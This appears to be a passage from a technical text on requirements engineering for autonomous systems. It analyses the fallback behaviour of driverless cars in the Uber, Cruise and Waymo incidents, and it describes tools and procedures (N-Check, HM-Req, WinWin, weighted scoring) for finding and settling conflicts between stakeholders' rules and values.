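Running a second copy of a network, the usual remedy for hardware faults, does not catch the network's mistakes, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same image. Developers can add a component to detect unfamiliar input, as SMIRK's did, but this component can also be wrong. As the National Academies explain, a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object is unusual in some other respect, the network may represent it as something familiar.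 A detector that checks whether the system is at the edge of its operational design domain has a similar weakness if it uses a learned component to recognise fog. Developers can test these detectors on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but before deployment they cannot check whether those objects resemble the ones the system will encounter.

A car cannot determine when its detector is wrong, so the parties have to agree on indirect signs that trigger a reaction, such as low confidence, two sensors that disagree, or an object whose classification keeps changing. These signs will often appear when nothing is wrong, so the first reaction should be mild. For example, the National Academies recommend that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down and move closer, because it may recognise the object from there.

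### Uber's one-second delay

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had time for such a reaction. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h and was more than 100 metres away. Steady braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and finally as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane when she was walking across the road. The system reported no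 sensor or system failure.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The company told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the second began.

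The software would then brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake at maximum to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

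The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the delay. The limit therefore mattered more than the delay, and anyone negotiating only over the delay would have missed it.

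The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. This partly supports Uber's decision to rely on her. But that decision depended on an expectation, in van Lamsweerde's sense, that she would keep watching a machine that usually drove itself. People in that position tend to stop paying attention. The investigators called this automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective measures against it.

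Even an alert at the start of the suppressed second might not have been enough, because it would have given the operator 1.2 seconds to respond. According to research cited in the Cruise filing, attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect. If a person is the fallback, they need time to notice the alert, understand the situation and act, so the alert has to come while the danger is still uncertain. That means more false alerts, which may teach the operator to ignore alerts.

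Uber had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. After the crash, it made both available while its own software was driving. It changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to use the maximum permitted braking even when this can only make a collision less severe.

Uber's original design protected the occupants and the drivers behind from unnecessary braking, but it left people in the road dependent on one operator's attention. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor in the crash. Stronger oversight might have forced Uber to justify the design to someone outside the company.

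### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the driver fled. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 30 km/h. It ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

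Most of the detail comes from a technical analysis that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and released with many passages blacked out. Koopman used the same material and advises readers to assume that it shows Cruise in the best possible light. Exponent thought the first impact might have been unavoidable. Koopman is more critical because Exponent's calculations show that braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in the lane would have prevented that impact. They agree that the car should not have moved off afterwards.

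Cruise had specified different reactions to collisions, depending partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. The car was to make an emergency stop in its lane after a more severe collision, and to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, after a less severe one. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly located her beside the car, recorded a side impact and triggered the reaction for a less severe collision.

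The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the digital map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for a better position. The car stopped about seven seconds later, when a mismatch in its wheel speeds put it into a degraded state. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

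When reacting to a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so its failure to recognise a pedestrian did not cause the wrong reaction. That rule was cautious, but Cruise had no equally cautious rule for an uncertain position. Exponent observes that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

The field for who must know about a failure was also inadequate. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander called them. When responders arrived, they had to use the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

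Cruise also needed a rule for when the rest of its fleet could keep operating. It kept its other cars running after the accident, and its chief executive defended this by calling the event extremely rare. Koopman argues that Cruise should have paused operations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of a dispute over whether the company had told officials about the dragging. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

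### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

Koopman conjectures that criticism of Cruise before the accident may have led its designers to favour pulling over quickly, which is plausible. He reports that the company and the city had clashed over cars that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a line of stationary Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district. Later that month, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the state asked the company to reduce its operations.

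Each party can have good reasons for wanting either reaction:

- **Passengers** in a car that stops in its lane could be hit from behind and may have to get out among moving traffic. They would usually rather stop at the kerb, unless the fault makes the drive there dangerous.
- **People on the road** include drivers stuck behind the car, who want it to move. A cyclist in the lane beside it has reason to want it to stay put if its sensors have failed, and so does anyone lying underneath it.
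- **Emergency services** need clear streets on the way to a fire. At a collision, they may need the car to remain exactly where it is while they free an injured person.
- **The operator** has to collect the car from wherever it stops. A blocked street brings complaints and pressure from regulators, while an injury during a pull-over can cost the company its permit.

A single rule for every failure is therefore likely to serve somebody badly. Koopman agrees that cars should generally leave traffic lanes quickly, but thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified after a collision, despite the disruption. He argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under it. The parties could write this as "pull over, unless the car has hit something", and then specify who may cancel the wait and what must be checked first.

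Waiting for human help works less well when many cars need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking their turn. They sometimes also send remote staff a request to confirm their choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions one Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. In some cases, the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

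This can happen even when no car is faulty. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they handle 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes for an answer. Stopping to ask for help is a cautious response for one car, but 200 stopped cars can block an ambulance's route. The requirement therefore needs to set a time limit for the human answer and specify what the car does if no answer comes.

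Shortly after 7 p.m., Waymo announced that it had suspended its service. Mission Local (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying this was to keep riders safe and leave emergency crews clear access. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. It said it was now giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. These statements came from the company itself within days of the event, and are weak evidence of how the fleet would behave next time.

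If the software change makes cars ask for confirmation less often, they will block fewer streets but cross more junctions without a human check. Whether this makes the city safer depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes, and Waymo gives no figure for that.

More information about power cuts would not help cars that have lost contact with their staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also affected mobile phone networks, and in an earthquake or fire hundreds of frozen cars could be in the way. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that a company whose cars handle a blackout badly should have to prove that they would handle an earthquake. Such a test would let emergency services help set the requirement before a disaster, when they can still reject a poor answer.

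### What the rules require of the fallback

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while a driver remains available. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. The car slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². Once it has stopped, it cannot move off until the driver acts.

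These rules give numbers for several of the fields. They favour drivers behind the car, who get a warning and a gradual stop, and they leave the manufacturer to design the monitors that determine when the system has failed. The original version also kept the car in its lane, so it might stop in moving traffic, but amendments in 2022 allowed lane changes. Rules that require the car to wait first for a driver to respond are of little use for driverless taxis.

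California's Vehicle Code is less precise. If the technology fails and the operator does not take control, the car must be able to come to a complete stop. The state's 2018 rules for driverless cars describe the minimal risk condition as a low-risk operating condition that the car resorts to automatically. A stop in the lane and a stop at the kerb can both fit this wording. The wording also does not specify how long the car may block a lane or what it must check before moving after a collision, so the manufacturer decides.

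A California law passed in 2024 gives emergency services more influence from July 2026. Officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Responders must also be able to speak to a remote operator through the car. The law was passed before the power cut. It would help firefighters when a working car blocks their route, but a car without a network connection cannot receive the instruction.

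Experts also lack a common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a car leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. Engineers and researchers called for one at a seminar in April 2024, which Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues summarise in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. Until there is one, a manufacturer can comply with the wording of the law even if the car reacts in a way that the people around it have never accepted.

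### When no reaction is safe for everyone

For some failures, every available reaction will injure someone in some cases. Suppose a driverless car's camera fails at 50 km/h, with a lorry close behind, a pedestrian crossing ahead and a lay-by 200 metres further on. The table gives invented figures for how many people would be seriously injured in 10,000 such failures.

| Reaction | Occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
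|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Slow down gently in the lane | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drive slowly to the lay-by | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the parties want the fewest injuries overall, the car should drive to the lay-by. If they put people outside the car first, because those people did not choose to take part, it should brake hard. If they want to keep injuries in the worse-off group as low as possible, it should slow down gently. If the specification leaves out the rule, whoever programs the reaction will make the choice.

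Germany has given a partial answer. In 2017 a government ethics commission concluded that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those not involved. A 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority, and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. The commission's principle seems to favour hard braking in the table, but it is unclear whether a few extra injuries in 10,000 failures amount to "sacrificing" anyone. The law's priority for life over property does not help here, because people are at risk in all three rows.

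A ranking also works only if the car identifies its situation correctly. Cruise had sensibly ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone, but its car still reacted wrongly because it had misjudged the pedestrian's position. The parties therefore need to decide what the car should do when the situation is unclear. They could require it to assume the worse case and, after any impact with a possible person, stay where it is until somebody has checked. More cars would then block traffic after harmless knocks, and the fire service and the drivers behind would have to agree to that.

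## Finding conflicts between recorded values

Suppose the parties accept the rule "pull over, unless the car has hit something" and another that every car must leave an area within five minutes when the fire service orders it out. The rules conflict if a car in that area has just hit somebody and has to stay where it is. The parties could easily accept both without thinking of this case. A document with 30 rules contains 435 pairs of rules, many of which will conflict only in unusual circumstances.

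Software can help find conflicts between recorded values before anyone uses the system. One method searches for contradictions between written rules, and another compares the values that stakeholders attach to the same requirement.

### Writing norms as rules

A normative requirement sets a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural limit on what a system does. Beverley Townsend and colleagues took the initials of these five words and introduced SLEEC rules in 2022. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), such rules describe how a system should respond to particular conditions and do not set its overall aims. They have this form:

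**when** trigger **then** response **within** time **unless** defeater

A rule for a care robot might be "when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, then the robot opens them within 30 minutes, unless the user is undressed". The trigger is an event, the user's request. "Undressed" is a measure, something the robot can sense or look up at any moment. The "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels the response and can also replace it with another.

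The rules stay close to English so that lawyers and ethicists can write them, but each has one exact meaning, which may not be what its writer intended. The defeater in the curtain rule only removes the robot's duty to open the curtains, so a robot that opens them in front of an undressed user has not broken the rule. To forbid this, the writer has to add "in which case the robot does not open them".

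Rules with several exceptions, or "defeaters", are harder to interpret. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a version of the curtain rule with a second exception, where the robot does open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. Earlier formal versions treated "unless" as "or", which leads to logical inconsistencies when a rule has more than one exception.

People can also disagree about when an exception applies. For example, a rule might say "after a fall, the robot calls the user's daughter, unless the user objects, in which case it asks again, unless the user is bleeding, in which case it calls an ambulance". If the user is bleeding and has not objected, some readers will think the robot should call the daughter, because they take the last exception to apply only to users who object. In the usual rule language, the last exception, or "defeater", takes precedence, so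 the robot calls an ambulance.

The wording matters even more if the rules control the machine directly. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), SLEEC rules for mealtimes, smoke alarms and falls act as guardrails while a care robot is running. If two of these rules conflict, the robot cannot follow both.

### Five faults in a set of rules

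Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, present a method called N-Check that looks for five kinds of fault:

- **Vacuous conflict:** whenever a certain rule applies, the system has to break some rule. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after a request.
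- **Situational conflict:** the system has to break a rule in some situations but not in others.
- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would not allow the system to do anything new. "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" is redundant if the robot must signal as soon as it gets the request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. If the 20 minutes become 40, the rule is no longer redundant.
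- **Excessive restriction:** the rules prevent something that the system is supposed to do. Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It then has to leave within 25 minutes, so it cannot stay with the user for half an hour.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules allow something that stakeholders want to prevent, such as opening the curtains on an undressed user.

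Situational conflicts can depend on timing. In an example adapted from Feng and colleagues, a robot that has called for support must unlock the front door within 40 minutes to let a helper in. If the user asks for privacy, the robot must not unlock the door for the next 30 minutes.

If the user asks for privacy 5 minutes after the call, the robot can still unlock the door between minutes 35 and 40. If the user asks 10 minutes after the call and the door is still locked, the ban on unlocking it lasts until the deadline, so the robot must break a rule. The robot can avoid this conflict by unlocking the door straight after the call.

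### How the checker searches

A satisfiability checker is a program that takes a set of statements and searches for a situation in which all of them are true. If it finds one, it outputs that situation as an example. If none exists, it can produce a proof of this. N-Check translates the rules into logic and adds a different statement for each fault:

| Fault | What the checker combines | Sign of the fault |
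|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, and "this rule applies" | No solution |
| Redundancy | All the other rules, and "the system breaks this rule" | No solution |
| Excessive restriction | All the rules, and a desired behaviour | No solution |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, and an unwanted behaviour | A solution |

For an insufficiency, the solution is an example of the unwanted behaviour, with the time of each event. For the other faults in the table, N-Check uses the proof to highlight the clauses that cause the problem, so readers can ignore the rest.

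Situational conflicts are harder to find because the checker must find a history after which every possible future breaks a rule. N-Check looks for a simpler pattern, in which one rule requires an event but other rules forbid it for all the remaining time, as with the locked door. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it misses some that arise only because another rule forces a further event later. Finding no conflicts therefore does not guarantee that the rules never conflict.

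The checks for restriction and insufficiency also depend on people to describe the desired or unwanted behaviour. If nobody thinks of the case where the user is undressed, N-Check will not search for it.

### Privacy and a patient at high risk

A body-sensor network monitors a patient's vital signs, combines the readings in a central hub and detects when the patient's health is at risk. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, describe a conflict between two of its rules. In simplified form, with illustrative time limits, the rules are:

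- **Notification rule:** when the patient asks to stop monitoring and the risk is high, then the system notifies the caregiver within 5 minutes.
- **Privacy rule:** when the patient asks for privacy, then the system does not notify the caregiver for 60 minutes, unless the patient has agreed to such notifications.

The search for a conflict runs roughly as follows:

1. The checker assumes that the notification rule applies, so the patient has asked to stop monitoring and the risk is high. The system now has 5 minutes to notify the caregiver.
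2. It looks for a rule that could forbid the notification. The privacy rule does so if the patient asks for privacy at the same moment and has not agreed to notifications.
3. It compares the times. The 60-minute ban covers all of the 5 minutes, so the system has to break one of the rules.
4. It outputs this situation and highlights the two clauses that conflict.

The situation depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the patient asks to stop monitoring, whether the risk is high, whether the patient asks for privacy, and whether the patient has agreed to notifications. The rules conflict in only one of the 16 combinations, so a doctor and a patient could each read both rules carefully and miss the conflict.

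The notification rule protects the patient from harm, and the privacy rule protects the patient's right to decide. The parties could add "unless the risk is high" to the privacy rule, or "unless the patient has asked for privacy" to the notification rule. Either change removes the contradiction, but with the first the caregiver may hear something the patient wanted to keep private, and with the second a patient could collapse without anyone knowing. Neither change is logically better, so the parties still need a way to decide between them.

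### What N-Check found in agreed rules

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems, including a care robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, a car that gives way to emergency vehicles and a system that keeps drivers attentive. Eight stakeholders (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules for them. For each system, a small mixed group drafted the rules, then met to review and agree on them before the researchers ran the checker.

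The paper's abstract reports 62 issues, but the detailed results contain 68 that the stakeholders accepted as real:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Excessive restriction | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 40 for 233 rules, so the exact number is uncertain. By any of these counts, rules that people had discussed and agreed on still had many faults.

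The stakeholders had probably removed the vacuous conflicts during their own review, because a rule that always causes trouble is easy to notice. The 20 situational conflicts are more worrying. Each involved only two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures had particular values. Kolyakov and colleagues describe one such conflict for a care robot. One rule requires the robot to call the emergency services when a smoke alarm sounds, but another forbids the call because the user is lying on the floor and has not consented to it.

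Eight of the 20 conflicts were in the rules for keeping drivers attentive. Those rules also prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes. Stakeholders can therefore sincerely accept every rule in a document even when a system cannot follow all of them together.

Some of the checker's results raised questions of value that nobody had settled. For example, the stakeholders had to discuss whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. They dismissed six reported insufficiencies as spurious because they had described the unwanted behaviour too broadly.

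Stakeholders usually fixed a fault by adding a rule. Additions made up about 60% of their changes, while 23% refined a rule, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. For the car that gives way to emergency vehicles, they started with 19 rules and added 20. Each new rule can conflict with the existing ones, so the group has to run the check again.

All eight stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although the researchers kept them separate from the people who developed the method. None took part as a patient or care-home resident, and the study had no comparison group. The study is good evidence that a checker finds conflicts that careful experts overlook, but weak evidence that a pedestrians' association could use one without a lot of help.

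### Making the results readable

The LEGOS-SLEEC tool carries out these checks. Its first version showed the value of every measure at every moment, and the systems had 25 measures on average. The 2025 version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. For an insufficiency, it also lists existing rules that mention the same events, so users can decide whether to edit one of them or write a new rule.

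Kolyakov and colleagues tested the change with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved faults faster with the new version, and the psychologist's time for a situational conflict fell by 60%. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also completes words as people type. On the care robot, the doctor resolved a conflict faster with the old version than the philosopher and the engineer did with the new one. With four people, it is hard to separate the effect of the tool from differences between its users.

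Another checker, SLEECVAL, reports a conflict only as a sequence of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) passes this output, the rules and a description of the system to a large language model, which explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two ways to resolve it. In one example, a rule requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call if the emergency level is low.

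Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on rules in which the researchers had planted errors. Each group had 25 minutes per task. With the language model, both groups fixed all four faulty rules, one group in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, they fixed two out of four before time ran out. The difference is more convincing because both groups used the model on their first task, so practice should have helped them on the second task, without the model. Two groups are still very few, however.

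The study counted the rules as repaired once the checker found no more conflicts. In the example, the group could remove the conflict by deleting the rule against calls for minor falls. But someone may have asked for that rule because they didn't want an ambulance at the door every time they stumbled. The language model is useful for explaining a conflict, but the stakeholder who wanted a rule should have to approve any change to it.

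### Linking each rule to a goal

A group can only consult the relevant stakeholder if it knows why each rule is there. Silva Junior and colleagues therefore generate the rules from the stakeholders' goals. They record three types of goal. Functional goals describe what the system is for, normative goals specify which values it must respect, and adaptation goals describe how it should change when circumstances change.

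One normative goal for the body-sensor network is that the patient consents to having their vital signs measured. The record states the value behind the goal (autonomy), its sources (medical ethics and data-protection law) and the condition the system must meet. The team breaks each goal down into tasks, and software turns the tasks into SLEEC rules. If the checker finds a conflict between two rules, the team can trace both back to the values they serve.

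The researchers took a different conflict to negotiation than the one about notifying the caregiver. It arises when a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule forbids outdoor tracking from continuing under the new consent, but another requires the system to carry out outdoor tracking once it has started.

Two requirements-engineering experts and the system's engineer took part in the negotiation session, but no patients did. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system, so the three participants decided to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after the patient changed their consent.

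The new rules remove the contradiction, but a patient who reduced their consent may still wear sensors that record them outdoors. A patient who mainly feared that others would see their data might accept this, but one who did not want to be measured at all probably would not. Anonymous data could also be less useful in an emergency, when the caregiver needs to know which patient is ill. A patient or a nurse might have raised either problem.

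The session is evidence that a goal model and a checker can help engineers find an alternative they all accept, but it provides no evidence about whether patients would accept that alternative. The record of the decision should include who made it.

### Scoring the distance between values

Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026) developed HM-Req for requirements that involve monitoring people, such as tracking where workers are so that robots don't hit them. It starts from the stakeholders' values and does not require them to write conflicting rules.

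The values come from a list of 56 that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992 after studies in 20 countries. They belong to ten broad types, including security, power and self-direction. Schwartz arranged the values on a two-dimensional map based on correlations between them. Values close together on the map are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

The method has five steps:

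1. The requirements engineer picks out the requirements that involve monitoring people.
2. The engineer rewrites each one in a restricted form of English with 87 permitted verbs, and lists the stakeholders it concerns.
3. Each of those stakeholders chooses a value from Schwartz's list and explains the choice in a short statement.
4. The software measures the distance on the map between each pair of chosen values. It scales the distances so that identical values score 0 and the two values furthest apart score 1.
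5. A dashboard colours each requirement a deeper red the higher its average score, and the engineer uses this to prepare a meeting.

In Pfister and colleagues' example, the requirement is to track workers by GPS while they are in dangerous areas:

| Stakeholder | Value chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Freedom (self-direction) | Does not want to be identified while being tracked |
| Manager | Authority (power) | Wants to find out who is accountable after an accident |
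| Product owner | Health (security) | Wants to protect the workers |

The worker and the manager have a joint score of 0.55, in the highest quarter of possible scores, while the manager and the product owner have a joint score of about 0.27. The engineer would therefore want to discuss the requirement with the worker and the manager first.

Pfister and colleagues describe the score as a naive baseline that should help a team decide which possible conflicts to discuss first. It neither measures whether a requirement is ethical nor resolves conflicts automatically. They warn that a low score does not rule out a conflict and that a requirement with a high score may still be acceptable. They also lacked Schwartz's underlying data, so they used distances on the map, which makes the scores less precise.

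The restricted English has been tested more thoroughly than the score. Of 84 monitoring requirements from projects that the researchers had not used to design it, 66 fitted completely, 15 partly and 3 not at all. To evaluate the dashboard, the researchers surveyed 17 people, mostly researchers and engineers, and interviewed one expert. Sixteen of the 17 thought the dashboard would probably make value conflicts easier to detect. But they only looked at screenshots and an online version, and did not use it in a real dispute. Nobody has yet compared the scores with stakeholders' actual disagreements.

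Averaging can hide one stakeholder's disagreement with the rest. Suppose four people choose the same value and a fifth chooses one at a distance of 0.55. Six of the ten pairs score 0 and four score 0.55, so the average is 0.22. The requirement looks less contentious than one that concerns only a worker and a manager, although the fifth person disagrees just as strongly. A detailed view shows the score for each pair, so the engineer should check the highest score as well as the average.

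### What each method misses

The two methods can treat the same dispute very differently. In the earlier braking example, a pedestrians' association wanted the car to brake if the probability of a pedestrian was above 1%, and an association of car owners wanted it to brake only above 10%. If each group writes its view as a rule, a satisfiability checker will find that the rules conflict at every probability between the two thresholds, including 5%.

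HM-Req could easily miss this conflict. The pedestrians might choose health as their value because they don't want to be run over, and the car owners might choose it because they don't want another car to hit them from behind. The two groups' score would be 0, although they want the car to do opposite things when the probability is 5%.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The worker and the manager might both accept a system that shows only that somebody is in a dangerous area and reveals the person's name only after an accident. If their values stay the same, their score is still 0.55, because the calculation ignores the wording of the requirement. A requirement to track workers in dangerous areas would also get the same score as one to track them all day.

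The score also depends on how people label their reasons. The manager could have chosen health, since finding out who caused an accident may help to prevent the next one. The manager's score with the product owner would then fall from about 0.27 to 0, without any change in what the manager wants the system to do. In this example, the written reasons are more informative than the number because they show that one person does not want to be identified and another wants to identify people.

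Checking with logic has different weaknesses. A checker treats "high risk" as one measure with one value, even if the parties understand it differently. The patient may think it means death is close, while the engineer has defined it as a one-in-a-hundred chance of needing hospital treatment that day. The rules can be consistent, and the patient will still feel deceived when the caregiver rings. The parties need to agree on how the system measures each term before they rely on the check.

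SLEEC rules also treat their measures as correct and have no field for an error rate. If a learned component detects whether the user is undressed and is wrong one time in twenty, the robot will sometimes open the curtains at the wrong moment even though it follows every rule. The component therefore still needs its own ML safety requirement.

Neither method can find a conflict with a value that nobody has recorded. If only the car owners write a braking rule, the checker finds no conflict, and HM-Req has no second value to compare. N-Check's test for insufficiency helps a little because it requires stakeholders to describe what they want to prevent, but they can describe only what they think of.

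*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes using simulated situations to uncover missing values. Developers begin with rough assumptions about what each group wants and model how the vehicle and the people around it behave. They search the model for situations in which goals conflict, show these to stakeholders as animations or interactive scenes, and revise the assumptions after hearing their reactions.

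Their example is a car that overtakes cyclists at a legal distance but makes them uncomfortable. Cyclists who see the scene with different lighting and road surfaces might explain that they also mind noise, obstruction and being splashed. The example only illustrates the procedure, so it doesn't show how often such sessions uncover something new. But a cyclist is more likely to think of puddles when watching a car drive through one than when choosing from a list of 56 values. The parties could then write a rule requiring the car to leave more room on wet roads, and check whether that rule conflicts with the one about staying in its lane.

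## Deciding when stakeholders still disagree

Parties who know that two rules or values conflict still have to choose between them. In *Singapore Consensus*, a synthesis of AI safety research priorities, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call disagreement over how AI systems should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", but add that people can manage it in ways they accept, as many institutions do by voting. The available procedures differ in what the parties have to supply and in who bears the consequences of a bad result.

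### Negotiating terms that everyone accepts

WinWin is a method for negotiating software requirements that Barry Boehm developed with others at the University of Southern California. In *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions*, Boehm, Bose and colleagues (1994) objected that existing methods often considered only developers, users and customers, and neglected other stakeholders, who sometimes include the general public. *A Systematic Mapping of Software Requirements Negotiation Techniques* reports that most of the techniques it identified are variations of WinWin.

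Each stakeholder starts by entering *win conditions*, the things they want from the project. A win condition that everybody accepts becomes an *agreement*. If somebody objects, the group records the conflict as an *issue*, then proposes and revises *options* for resolving it until everyone accepts one. The negotiation is complete when agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open.

In the earlier dispute over when the car should brake, the pedestrians' association wanted a probability threshold of 1% and the car owners wanted 10%. Their win conditions might be "the car brakes for anyone who may be in its path" and "the car doesn't brake hard for shadows". One option is to brake gently from 1% and fully from 10%, much like the two-stage controller that Bennaceur and colleagues tried in simulation. Both groups could accept this, because their win conditions conflict less than their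 thresholds do. An advantage of negotiation is that the parties can invent an option nobody had proposed.

Boehm (2000), in *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems*, argues that when some stakeholders win at another's expense, all of them usually end up losing. For example, a quick and sloppy product suits the developer and the customer at first, but it damages the developer's reputation and the customer has to pay for a replacement. This argument is weaker for pedestrians, who have no product to return. A manufacturer could sell a poor detector for years before the problem showed up in accident statistics.

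Boehm reports that teams used the tool successfully in more than 100 negotiations with real clients. Many were between students and university librarians who wanted a digital library. They are good evidence that the process works for people who want the same project to succeed, but weak evidence for a dispute in which one party would be safer if the project were cancelled. Boehm and Egyed (1998) also found that most win conditions in such projects were uncontroversial.

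In the first year, the librarians wanted to redo all the negotiations after seeing a prototype. Car owners might react the same way the first time their car brakes for a shadow, so they should try the settings on a test track before they negotiate them.

WinWin has no answer to a party that keeps refusing. The issue stays open, and whoever loses least by waiting has the strongest position.

### Scoring the options

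Weighted scoring gives every option a number, so it can produce a result even if nobody changes their mind. One common version is the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The parties compare two criteria at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and the method turns their answers into weights that add up to 1. They then compare the options in the same way on each criterion, which gives each option a score for that criterion. The method multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results to get the option's total.

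Suppose the comparisons give three braking thresholds these scores:

| Brake above | Avoiding misses | Avoiding false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The pedestrians' association considers avoiding misses four times as important as avoiding false alarms, so its weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The 1% threshold then scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, the highest of the three. The car owners consider avoiding false alarms twice as important as avoiding misses, so under their weights the 10% threshold scores highest, at 0.43.

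The method usually combines the groups' answers by taking the geometric mean of their ratios, √(4 × ½) ≈ 1.41. With that ratio, the 3% threshold scores highest, at 0.36, compared with 0.33 for 1% and 0.31 for 10%.

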